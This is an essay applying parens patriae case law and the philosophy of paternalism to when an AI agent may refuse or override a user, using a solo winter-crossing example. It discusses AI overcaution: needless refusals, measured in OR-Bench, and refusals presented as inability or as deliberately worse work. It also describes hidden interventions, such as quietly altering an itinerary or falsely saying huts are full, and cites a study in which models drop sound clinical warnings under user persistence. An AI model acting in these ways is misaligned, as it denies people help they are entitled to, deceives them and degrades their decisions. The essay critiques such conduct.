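# When an AI May Override a User for the User's Own Good: The Limits Courts Set on Parens Patriae

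## The state's parental power and the question for AI

Parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", is the power and duty of a state to protect people who cannot look after themselves, mainly children and adults with a serious mental illness or disability. English judges developed it over several centuries, and courts in countries that inherited English law still use it to order medical treatment, appoint guardians and take children out of abusive homes. For about two hundred years, judges and legislators have argued over whom the power covers and how much an official must prove before using it. Companies that make AI systems have begun to face a related problem, because a system that can plan, pay and send messages for a user will sometimes have good evidence that the user's instructions will hurt the user.

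Suppose a 52-year-old man asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to arrange a solo winter crossing of a mountain range. He wants it to book the train, reserve the huts and order the equipment tonight. The trip is legal, he has no dependants, and nobody else will be on the slope if there is an avalanche. The agent warns him that the avalanche bulletin is bad and that he has never walked the route in winter. He replies that he has read the bulletin, understands the risk and is going anyway, and repeats his request.

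The agent can do what he asks, or it can decline. It also has his card details and his sister's phone number, so it could hold the payment for a day or message her. To go against a user's stated wish, for that user's own good, is to override the user. May the agent override him in any of these ways, and on what conditions?

Published guidance leans towards doing what he asks. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers nearly this case. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can voice concern but should respect that the choice belongs to that person. OpenAI announced a revision of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new wording, under which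 a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Under that text, the model may raise a consequence the user has overlooked or suggest reconsidering, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

That deals with the easy version of the case. Neither passage settles what the agent should do if the man's messages have become confused, or if he asked it last month to stop him if he ever tried this. Courts have long dealt with such complications, which is why this report looks at their work.

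An AI company is not a state, and no legislature has given it a parent's authority. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding limits on when an AI may override a user than for justifying an override. If a court with long-recognised authority must establish incapacity before it takes over someone's decision, a company without that authority can hardly claim a lower standard when its product does something comparable. The argument is somewhat weaker when the AI only declines to help, since the man can still book his own train.

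### Two powers of the state

A state acts mostly for the public at large, using what lawyers call the police power. The legal scholar Dwyer (2025) points out in *Clarifying Parens Patriae* that this name is misleading, because the power covers building highways as well as enforcing the law. A ban on theft, for example, binds and serves everyone, whatever their mental abilities. By contrast, when a court orders surgery for a mentally disabled adult, it acts as parens patriae, making a decision that a competent adult would make alone.

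Dwyer observes that for every decision of this second kind, competent adults make an equivalent one for themselves. They choose their own doctors and homes, and they can choose in advance who will manage their money if they lose the ability. The state steps in only for people the law considers unable to govern their own lives. Dwyer estimates that this group is about a third of humanity, because it includes all minors.

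Some cases fall under both powers. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode has stopped eating and has also threatened to attack his neighbour. A state might seek his civil commitment, meaning confinement for psychiatric care outside the criminal law, either because he cannot keep himself alive or because the neighbour needs protection. Cornwell (1998), in *Understanding the Role of the Police and Parens Patriae Powers*, examined commitment on both grounds after *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the confinement of a sex offender beyond his prison term. Cornwell argued that even after that ruling, a diagnosis of an impulse-control disorder might not be enough to detain someone who neither threatens anyone's physical safety nor fails to meet basic needs. Each ground needs its own supporting facts. Otherwise an official who cannot show that the man is dangerous could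 claim that confinement will do him good, or could cite the neighbour's safety when unable to show that he needs care.

American lawyers also use the term for lawsuits that a state brings on behalf of its citizens, for instance against companies that fix prices. In *Hawaii v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1972), one such case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the term traditionally meant the king's power as guardian of people under a legal disability. This report is concerned only with the traditional meaning.

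### From feudal wardship to American courts

The earliest history is partly guesswork. The fullest judicial account comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), usually known as *Re Eve*, in which a mother wanted authority to consent to the sterilisation of her mentally disabled adult daughter. Justice La Forest, writing for the whole court, drew on Sir Henry Theobald's 1924 book on lunacy law. Theobald thought it most likely that Edward I took the care of people of unsound mind away from the feudal lords, who would otherwise have seized the land of any tenant unable to perform his feudal duties. *De Prerogativa Regis*, a document of the thirteenth or early fourteenth century, recognised and restricted a royal power that already existed.

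Wardship of children began separately, as a property right whose first purpose was to protect the guardian's interests. From the 1540s one royal court, the Court of Wards and Liveries, administered both wardship and the Crown's jurisdiction over people of unsound mind. When that court closed in 1660, the Crown gave the care of people of unsound mind to the Lord Chancellor, who headed the Court of Chancery and could act once a formal inquiry had found that a person was of unsound mind. Wardship of children should in theory have ended with the feudal tenures that produced it, but Chancery continued it by treating it as a branch of parens patriae, and in time it lost its connection with property.

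Dwyer places the real origin of parens patriae at this seventeenth-century transfer and regards the older wardship as chiefly a way to protect the Crown's income from land. Dwyer and Theobald disagree partly about whether to date the doctrine from the king's medieval control over vulnerable people or from when a court later began to exercise that control mainly for their sake.

*Wellesley v. Duke of Beaufort* (1827) became the case that later judges quoted. Wellesley, who was notorious for his affairs and foul language, wanted custody of his children after the death of his estranged wife, who had left them with her relatives. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, traced the court's authority to the king's duty towards those unable to care for themselves, and based that duty on the "obvious necessity" that the law place their care somewhere. He also explained that Chancery had acted only for children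 with property because it had no means of providing for the others, not because any rule of law required the restriction.

The newly independent American states took over the power along with the rest of English equity, the body of law that Chancery administered. Dwyer cites a finding that nobody recorded an objection. Courts and legislatures treated the power as something any enlightened government has. When a Pennsylvania court first relied on it to keep a child in public custody, in *Ex parte Crouse* (1839), it cited no authority. In 1890 the US Supreme Court described parens patriae as inherent in the supreme power of every state and called it a "beneficent function". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints*, the Court was upholding an Act under which Congress dissolved the Mormon church and seized its property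 because of polygamy.

### Why judges called the power almost unlimited

On appeal in the Wellesley litigation in 1828, Lord Redesdale told the House of Lords that the jurisdiction extended "as far as is necessary for protection and education". Lord Manners thought it "impossible to say what are the limits of that jurisdiction". There was a reason to leave the limits open. If a court's authority comes from a person's need for protection, a closed list of occasions for using it will eventually leave out someone who needs it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Legal Representation of Children in Canada* still gives this reason for the lack of a clearly defined limit.

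Two other features widened the power. It came from the royal prerogative, so judges did not need statutory authority for each use of it. It was also preventive. According to an 1842 treatise, Chancery would act on a mere suspicion that a child would be injured, and Lord Eldon had reasoned that the court should prevent damage it could not later repair.

The 1975 English case *Re X* shows that the power could be much broader in theory than in practice. A judge banned a book about the private life of a girl's father because she was fourteen and psychologically fragile, and might be badly hurt if she read it. The Court of Appeal lifted the ban, essentially because the judge had not weighed the public's interest in publication. Lord Denning still said that "No limit has ever been set to the jurisdiction", while Sir John Pennycuick added that there must obviously be "far‑reaching limitations in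 principle" on its exercise.

In *Re Eve*, the Supreme Court of Canada reconciled the two remarks. The power is unlimited in scope, so a court may use it in any range of situations, but the purpose and manner of its use are limited. The judges could therefore call the jurisdiction indefinable and also rule that no court may ever use it to authorise a non-therapeutic sterilisation.

Even the judges who read the power most broadly assumed that it covered only children and adults of unsound mind, and that somebody had to prove an adult's incapacity first. The power had no fixed limits over the people it covered, but it did not cover most adults. On the facts so far, it does not cover the man with the mountain trip. An AI developer who cites a broad duty of care towards users is using language that the courts reserved for a much narrower group.

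### Paternalism in Mill, Dworkin and Feinberg

Philosophers have argued about the same conduct under the name of paternalism, which means acting against or without someone's wishes to benefit that person. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

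Mill then gave the example of an official who sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. The official may seize the traveller and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the traveller does not want to fall into the river. Mill added a qualification that matters more for the mountain case. When harm is possible but not certain, only the traveller can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

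Mill would not let the agent hold the man's money, because it has already warned him and an avalanche is possible but not certain. It is less clear whether Mill would object if the agent only refused to help. He was arguing against compulsion, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion, and he thought people were free to keep away from conduct they dislike. Refusing to sell a rope to a reckless climber, for example, is not obviously something he condemned.

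In his later formulation, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good. If the agent cancels the man's train ticket to keep him safe, the cancellation meets all three conditions. A plain warning does not meet the first. A refusal to book clearly meets the second and third if concern for him is the only motive, but whether it interferes with his liberty depends on how easily he can book elsewhere.

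These conditions identify paternalism but do not establish when it is justified. In an earlier essay, "Paternalism" (1972), Dworkin argued that rational people would agree in advance to some paternalism as a kind of insurance against their own lapses of judgment. He required the authorities to meet a heavy burden of proof about the harm and its likelihood, and to choose any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even if it is more expensive. On this view, a short delay before an irreversible step might be acceptable in the mountain case, but an outright block would be hard to defend while the agent could still help the user choose a safer week.

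In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg drew the distinction between soft and hard paternalism that most later writers use. A soft paternalist would delay a dangerous choice long enough to find out whether it is voluntary, and would interfere further only if it is substantially involuntary because the person is misinformed, under pressure or mentally impaired. A hard paternalist would also protect competent adults from choices that are fully their own. Feinberg rejected the hard form and accepted the soft one, though he doubted that it should be called paternalism. In the mountain case, the soft form allows the agent to check that the man has read the current bulletin and that nobody is pushing him into the trip. Once it has confirmed both, only hard paternalism could justify further obstruction.

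Soft paternalism can turn into hard paternalism. Feinberg sensibly wanted more assurance that a choice is voluntary as the stakes rise, but someone applying that standard may decide that nobody in his right mind would plan such a trip, and so treat the danger of the choice as proof that the chooser is impaired. That is hard paternalism under the other name. Parens patriae over adults is soft paternalism in its basic design, and courts have had to resist the same reasoning.

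### Refusing, intervening and protecting others

An override can be a refusal, in which the AI withholds some or all of the help the user wants, or an intervention, in which the AI or the company operating it acts on the user's affairs, for example by blocking a payment or alerting a relative. A refusal leaves the man roughly where he was before he asked. A message to his sister discloses his plans, may start a family quarrel or a police search, and cannot be taken back. Anthropic's document supports treating the two differently, since it generally holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's funds into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions.

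The distinction between refusing and intervening depends on the refusal being open. Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it is not helping, even if it does not give its reasons, and never to present deliberately worse work as its best effort. If the agent quietly left the most dangerous stage out of the itinerary, it would be much closer to intervening than to refusing, because the man would set off relying on a plan he did not know had been altered.

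Protecting third parties is a separate matter. If the man proposed to take his nine-year-old nephew, or if his route crossed a loaded slope above a village, the agent would have reasons that do not depend on the man's own good, and the right comparison would be the police power. For such conflicts, Anthropic compares its AI to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. The chance that rescuers may have to go out after him does not seem to justify overriding his choice of a solo trip unless the danger to particular rescuers is concrete, because almost any private risk could be treated as public on that basis. Mill answered similar arguments by saying that society can bear remote and contingent harms for the sake of freedom.

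### The limits that came later

Courts and legislatures gradually set conditions on this power, whose limits Lord Manners could not define. An adult must lack capacity for the decision in question, where capacity means the ability to understand and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. There must be a real danger, and officials should choose the least restrictive alternative, the mildest measure that would avert it. The decision must follow either the person's best interests or substituted judgment, meaning what the person would have chosen if able. Those who want to override someone must prove their case. American civil commitment requires clear and convincing evidence, a standard above "more likely than not", and the judges in *Re Eve* required more caution as the proposed measure grew more serious. The person is entitled to notice, a hearing before a neutral decider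 and later review. The US Supreme Court extended some of these protections to juvenile courts in *In re Gault* (1967). Some of these rules are relaxed briefly in emergencies, and consent given in advance can sometimes replace present consent. If the power is understood as fiduciary, like a trustee's, whoever holds it owes loyalty to the protected person alone.

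## When refusing to help overrides a user

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to book a winter crossing, and the agent declines, tells him so, and does nothing else. He still has his money, his phone and his plan, so many people would say the agent hasn't overridden him. If they are right, an AI company can refuse such requests for any reason, much as a shop can decide not to stock climbing ropes. Others would say the agent has decided for him what risks he should take, and has used the only means it had to impose that decision. Courts have dealt with both arguments, mostly in cases brought by patients.

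### The argument that a refusal overrides nobody

The argument is that nobody owes the man their assistance, and that he remains free to act without it. In English law, the Court of Appeal's decision in *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005) supports the first claim. Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow, although his mind would stay clear until shortly before death. He feared that doctors would then stop feeding him by tube because they thought his life no longer worth living, so he challenged the General Medical Council's guidance to British doctors. The trial judge, Mr Justice Munby, largely agreed with him, reasoning that a competent patient's wish to be fed settles what is in that patient's best interests, and that doctors caring for Burke must either feed him or transfer him to someone who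 would.

The appeal judges set this ruling aside. They accepted that a competent patient may decline any treatment, even one that would save his life, but said this did not entitle him to any treatment he wants. They adopted a sequence the Council had proposed. The doctor decides which treatments would bring an overall clinical benefit and offers those. The patient picks one or none of them, for good reasons, irrational reasons or none. If he wants a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it and offer to arrange a second opinion, but need not provide the treatment.

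The law was nevertheless on Burke's side on the point that mattered to him. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive, which for Burke would normally mean tube feeding. The Court of Appeal said that his wish to be fed would reinforce that duty but would not be its source. A doctor who stopped feeding him against his wishes, in order to end his life, would have no defence to a murder charge. The court's decision attracted little criticism, but *Taking account of the views of the patient* (2007) criticised it, arguing that Munby had understood Burke's predicament accurately and that some in the medical community misinterpreted Munby's judgment.

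American constitutional law requires even less of the state. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Joshua DeShaney, a small boy who lived with his father. A county caseworker had spent months recording suspicious injuries to Joshua. In March 1984 his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated the Constitution. The majority said that the guarantee of due process limits what government may do to people but does not oblige it to protect them from one another, even when officials know of the danger and have said they will help. The state would have had a duty to protect Joshua if it had restrained his freedom to look after himself, as it does when it imprisons someone or commits them to an institution.

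If the government had no constitutional duty to rescue Joshua, an AI company can hardly have a duty to reserve a hut for a climber. But both rulings concern what a person can claim from someone else, and a refusal might be paternalistic even if the person had no claim to the help, just as a gift can be insulting even though nobody had to give it.

### Shiffrin's reply

The first of Gerald Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism is an interference with liberty or autonomy. *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case that tests these conditions. A father doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in her interests. She had no legal claim to the inheritance and can do everything she could do before. It is hard to find an interference with her liberty, yet the father's conduct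 certainly looks paternalistic.

The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin accounted for cases like this in a 2000 essay on contract law. On her account, a person acts paternalistically, by act or omission, when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's on a matter that is legitimately that other person's to control, because they regard their own as better. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) builds on this view and explains why an omission can qualify. Someone who withholds a fact for another person's benefit leaves that person to deliberate as before. But she withholds it because she expects him to act differently without it, and she prefers that outcome. She is steering his choice just as if she had acted to change it.

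Whether a refusal is paternalistic therefore depends heavily on its motive. The agent is being paternalistic if it declines to book because the trip would be bad for the man, but not if it declines because the huts forbid automated reservations or because he plans to bring his young nephew. We can apply this test without settling whether an AI system has beliefs, because the people at the company who chose the rule had reasons for it. Cholbi adds that people can act paternalistically without noticing that they think themselves the better judge.

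Shiffrin was writing about the rule that lets courts decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She thought it misleading to call that rule paternalistic, since a court may simply not want to help one party exploit another. An AI company could likewise defend a refusal by saying that it merely prefers to have no part in dangerous trips. This defence works well when the company fears a lawsuit or harm to someone else. It works less well when the only harm is to the user, because the company's reluctance then depends on its view that the user should not take the risk, and the user disagrees.

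Shiffrin's account shows that a refusal can be paternalistic, but not that it is seriously wrong. Cholbi thinks paternalism always counts against an act but is not always decisive, and that some forms count more than others. He compares a friend who encourages him to be frugal by insisting on no birthday presents with one who disables the advertisements on his computer. The first friend controls only her own part in the exchange. An agent that declines to book the huts is more like the first friend, and an agent that freezes the man's card is more like the second. How much a refusal matters therefore depends largely on what the man can do next.

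### Three versions of the same refusal

Suppose first that he asks only for the stages of the route and the huts' phone numbers, which any guidebook prints. A refusal delays him by ten minutes and barely limits his liberty, though on Shiffrin's account it is still paternalistic if the agent refuses for his own good. It also protects him from almost nothing, which is a good reason not to refuse. If the agent refuses anyway, he needs to know that it refused. If it claims instead that it could not find the numbers, he may conclude that the huts close in winter and plan to sleep in a tent.

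An AI user can rely less on having an alternative than Burke could. A patient refused by one doctor can still try another, who may think differently. A company's rule applies to all of its users, and if the largest companies write similar rules, a user may get the same refusal from each of them.

Now suppose the man is blind and the huts take bookings only through a website his screen reader cannot handle. Without the agent, he has no practical way to make the trip. The closest precedent is the Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of JJ) v Spectrum Community Health CIC* (2023). JJ was a prisoner who could move only one finger, had no teeth and relied on carers to feed him. He regularly ate boiled sweets until 2021, when a speech and language therapist concluded that they put him at high risk of choking because he ate lying flat. His carers then stopped giving them to him. Everyone agreed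 that he had the capacity to decide to eat them. He told the court that choosing his food was "my last shred of humanity and dignity".

The Court of Appeal ruled against him. Following *Burke*, it held that a patient may choose only among the treatments a clinician is prepared to offer, and that feeding someone who cannot feed himself counts as treatment. But both sides accepted that withholding the sweets interfered with his right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the refusal had to be lawful, serve a permitted aim and be proportionate. The carers could point to the therapist's assessment, a doctor's opinion that solid food would put him at considerable risk of dying, and a real possibility that staff would be prosecuted. His lawyers argued that the carers should have considered raising him from his flat position, but he had declined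 the assessment that would have shown whether this was possible.

*JJ* supports asking a sole provider to justify refusing help. It also shows that refusal can be justified even when the person has full capacity, which is a difficulty for the view that a sole provider may refuse only people who lack it. However, the outcome depended heavily on what helping would have involved. Lady Justice King stressed that a carer would have to put the sweet into JJ's mouth, knowing that it might choke him to death and that his own advance decision ruled out resuscitation. An agent that reserves a hut is much less directly involved in any death, because the man still has to get up, check the morning's forecast and start walking. Article 8 binds public authorities, which ordinary AI companies are not, so the comparison can support a moral standard but not a legal claim.

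In the last version, the agent has bought a non-refundable train ticket and reserved two of the four huts before it decides that the trip is too dangerous. If it stops there, the man may try to cover two stages in one day because he has nowhere to sleep between them, and the refusal will have made his situation worse. Both *Burke* and *DeShaney* support treating this differently from a refusal at the start. Burke's doctors would owe him care because a hospital had accepted him as a patient. In *DeShaney*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the county had done nothing to make Joshua more vulnerable, and accepted that the county might have acquired a duty under Wisconsin tort law by undertaking to protect him.

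An agent should therefore raise its objections before it spends any money. If the forecast worsens halfway through the bookings, the agent can still stop, but it should tell the man what it has reserved, what remains to be booked and how to finish or cancel. This takes very little effort and leaves him able to act on his own decision.

### What the companies let users decide

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts rules by who can change them. Users can change many defaults, some by explicit instruction and others just by the way they write. OpenAI says it prefers to put rules in the second group, the most flexible one, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Users cannot change the rules a developer sets for an application, the rules OpenAI sets for particular products or groups of users, or the "root" rules that apply everywhere.

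Root rules are mostly prohibitions and cover behaviour that could cause direct physical harm to people. The definition makes no exception for harm that a competent adult chooses for himself. The rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, so a user cannot waive it by saying he is an adult and accepts the consequences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier revision, similarly allowed discussion of any idea so long as the model was not causing significant harm "to the user or others".

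Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on fixed levels, but it also lets users waive some protections and not others. A user can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help during a conversation about personal troubles, if nothing indicates a risk. When a life is in danger, Claude should still give basic safety information or point to emergency services.

Anthropic's document and OpenAI's October 2026 revision both lean towards leaving lawful risks, such as the winter crossing, to the user, but they treat self-harm differently. The distinction seems to depend on what the person is trying to do rather than on how likely he is to die, since the climber hopes to come home. Some requests fit neither category well. A person planning an extreme fast may want to be healthier, or may be unwell in a way that makes the fast a form of self-harm.

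The companies also differ on whether doing nothing is a safe choice. Under the 2025 spec, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and considers the risk of too much caution as real as the risk of harm. The difference is smaller than it looks, because conflicts between root rules should be rare. The spec's more important assumption is that overly restrictive developers will lose business in an open market, so OpenAI gives developers broad freedom to restrict what users can get. That is reasonable when a user can open a guidebook instead, but it doesn't help someone who has no other way to book.

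Neither company wants its model to lecture users when it refuses a request. Early versions of the Model Spec warned that a model that cites the rule behind its refusal can come across as preachy or condescending. Anthropic also worries that training Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might teach it more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. A lecture does not override the user, but it treats them paternalistically without protecting them.

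### Needless refusals and excessive deference

Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests or give in when they should hold firm.

In *OR-Bench*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Cui, Chiang and colleagues measured how often language models refuse harmless requests. They used language models to generate 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but have harmless answers, in ten categories that include self-harm. They added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. The models are now old, and the test does not separate refusals meant to protect the user from refusals meant to protect others. Still, the results show why a company cannot judge a refusal rule only by the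 harm it prevents.

OpenAI tried to ease this trade-off with safe completions, a training method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025). Earlier training taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. The newer method scores the answer itself, penalising breaches of the safety rules according to their severity and rewarding safe answers for being useful, which can include offering a safer alternative. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and reported gains in safety and helpfulness, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

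A partial answer usually leaves the user better off than a flat refusal. But it also makes it easier to override the user without their noticing, because a fluent answer does not look like a refusal. The model therefore has to tell the user when it has left something out.

In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite error. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance, split equally between older people, children and animals. A model acting as the doctor or vet advised a simulated caregiver for up to five exchanges. The caregiver asked neutral questions in some conversations and kept requesting a clinically worse option in others, while the patient's condition stayed the same. Another model judged whether the advice remained appropriate. The table gives results for the six models tested on all three groups. Its last two columns count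 only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange, neutral caregiver | Inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange, caregiver requesting the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
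| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the inappropriate advice came after the user persisted. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such advice in 7.1% of these cases at the first exchange and in 42.0% by the second. In one conversation it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby while still stating its clinical objections. Adding an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first helped only partly. In the children's cases, when a caregiver combined the worse request with a particular style of persuasion, the instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of inappropriate advice from 40.1% to 32.4%.

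The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On a matched subset, the worse request raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points in their ratings, compared with 46.7 in the automatic judge's. The researchers also simulated the caregivers and instructed them to keep asking, so the figures do not show how often this happens in real consultations.

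For 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues tested the same request from the patient and from an adult child. Compared with neutral conversations, inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet a competent patient may turn down the better treatment, while his child's preference does not settle what he should have. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, models seldom checked what the patient wanted. They asked about his preferences, or suggested finding out, in 12.6% of the first inappropriate answers and 17.5% of final answers in conversations where the advice stayed sound.

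Respecting even a competent patient's decision does not require changing the advice. In *Burke*, the doctor explains the options honestly and the patient chooses. One of the study's measures groups answers that merely permit the worse option with answers that recommend it, so it may count some proper deference to patients as a mistake. But a model that drops a sound warning because the user repeats himself fails to respect his autonomy, because it leaves him with worse information for his decision. If the man insists three times, the agent may book the huts, but it should not start telling him that the snow is safe.

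### When openness is enough

A refusal only has to be made openly when its reason is something other than the user's own good, such as a danger to other people or a law that binds the company. The same seems right for a refusal meant to protect the user if he can easily get the help elsewhere. Such a refusal is paternalistic and often a bad idea, but it leaves the decision with him. It would be excessive to require proof of incapacity before a company may decline to print, for example, a list of huts.

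An AI needs a stronger justification for refusing when it is the user's only practical source of help. *JJ* suggests a workable standard, which requires good evidence that this particular person is in serious danger and real consideration of milder ways to reduce it. A company may rarely know whether a user has alternatives, but it can ask him, and if he says he has none, it has little reason to assume otherwise. A refusal that strands someone partway through a task needs at least as much justification, because the AI helped create the danger he is now in.

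Refusing safety information to someone who is going ahead anyway is especially hard to defend. An agent that tries to protect a blind climber by refusing to read him the avalanche bulletin makes his trip more dangerous. OpenAI commits to easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, and it should keep that commitment even when the model declines to help with the activity itself.

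A hidden refusal is an intervention, like the quietly altered itinerary. If the agent falsely tells the man that the huts are full, he has no reason to look for help elsewhere. To justify that deception, the agent's makers would have to meet the conditions that courts set before taking a decision away from an adult, beginning with proof that he lacks the capacity to make it.

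## Incapacity as a condition

Judges and legislators have tried three tests for deciding when a court may take a decision away from a person. A status test depends on the class the person belongs to, such as children or "lunatics". An outcome test depends on the choice itself, and disqualifies people whose choice seems foolish enough. A functional test depends on how the person understands and reasons about the particular decision. Courts have moved towards the functional test, mainly because the other two repeatedly disqualified people who could decide for themselves.

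### Why courts moved away from status and outcome

Status tests are easy to apply because nobody has to examine the individual. The Law Commission for England and Wales explained in its 1991 consultation paper *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* that English law once counted minors, married women and people of unsound mind among those who could not perform certain legal acts. An adult whom a formal inquiry found to be of unsound mind seems to have lost every legal right except the right to make a will, which he kept if he was well enough. Under the Lunacy Act 1890, some detained patients automatically lost control of their property without any official having to assess whether they could manage it.

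An outcome test protects patients' right to decide only when they agree with their doctors, which is when they have little need of that protection. It does at least judge capacity by something the person has done.

Under the common law's functional test, a person has capacity if he understands in broad terms what he is doing and what will probably follow. In the Commission's summary, capacity depends on understanding rather than wisdom. The understanding required varies with the transaction, so a person needs less of it to buy something trivial than to give away his only valuable asset. Someone with delusions can still make a valid will if the delusions have not influenced how he leaves his property.

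Not every law used a functional test of capacity. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors could detain a patient who understood what hospital admission meant, if his disorder and his need for treatment were serious enough. The Commission noted that a lawyer might call such a patient legally incapacitated, while others would distinguish him from someone unable to make any decision.

### How the Mental Capacity Act tests capacity

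The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, begins with principles that bind anyone assessing capacity. The assessor must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that he lacks it. The assessor may not treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed. Nor may the assessor do so "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Under this wording, a bizarre choice can be a good reason to look into someone's capacity, but it cannot by itself prove that he lacks it.

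Under the functional test in section 3, the assessor asks whether the person can understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the result. Someone who fails any one part is unable to make the decision, but the Act makes each part fairly easy to pass. The person need only understand an explanation that suits them, perhaps in simple language or pictures, and remember the information long enough to decide. They can communicate by any means, including sign language. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing.

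Section 2 adds that the person must be unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance, permanent or temporary, in the functioning of the mind or brain. The UK Supreme Court held in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) that the assessor should ask first whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment explains the inability. This order makes it harder to infer incapacity from a diagnosis. Section 2 also forbids a finding of incapacity based merely on age or appearance, or on a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. Critics who rely on the UN disability convention object to linking incapacity to impairment at all.

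The American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso produced a similar list in 1988 that clinicians still widely use. A patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to his own situation, and reason with it. The Act does not list appreciation separately. For example, a patient might explain accurately that untreated gangrene kills, yet insist that his own blackened foot is only bruised. An English assessor would probably say that he cannot use or weigh the information because he cannot apply it to himself.

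These tests suggest that if the man planning a winter crossing starts to send confused messages, an AI agent should ask him to describe the avalanche warning in his own words. His answer would be better evidence of his capacity than his spelling mistakes. If he can describe the warning and say what he would do if the slope looked unstable, he has shown most of what capacity requires, even if his plan is bad.

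The rule about unwise decisions can be uncomfortable to apply. In the Court of Protection's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), a woman refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive. She feared growing old with fewer possessions and thought she had lost "her sparkle", though she also feared chronic illness and lifelong treatment. The judge expected her reasons to horrify many people but accepted that she could refuse.

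### Three patients who refused treatment

The functional test owes much to *Re C*, which the English High Court decided in October 1993. C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. When he developed gangrene, a surgeon estimated that he had at most a 15% chance of surviving unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital treating him refused to rule out a future amputation, so he asked the court for an injunction.

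*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, describes how far the doctors disagreed about C's capacity. C's own psychiatrist was sure he lacked the capacity to decide. But she had not heard that the smaller operation had reduced the risk, and the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment of him. An outside psychiatrist said the illness had reduced C's capacity without removing it. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed his doctors for the state of his foot. The surgeon had met many patients who refused amputation, thought C was much like them, and would not operate without his consent. Amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death.

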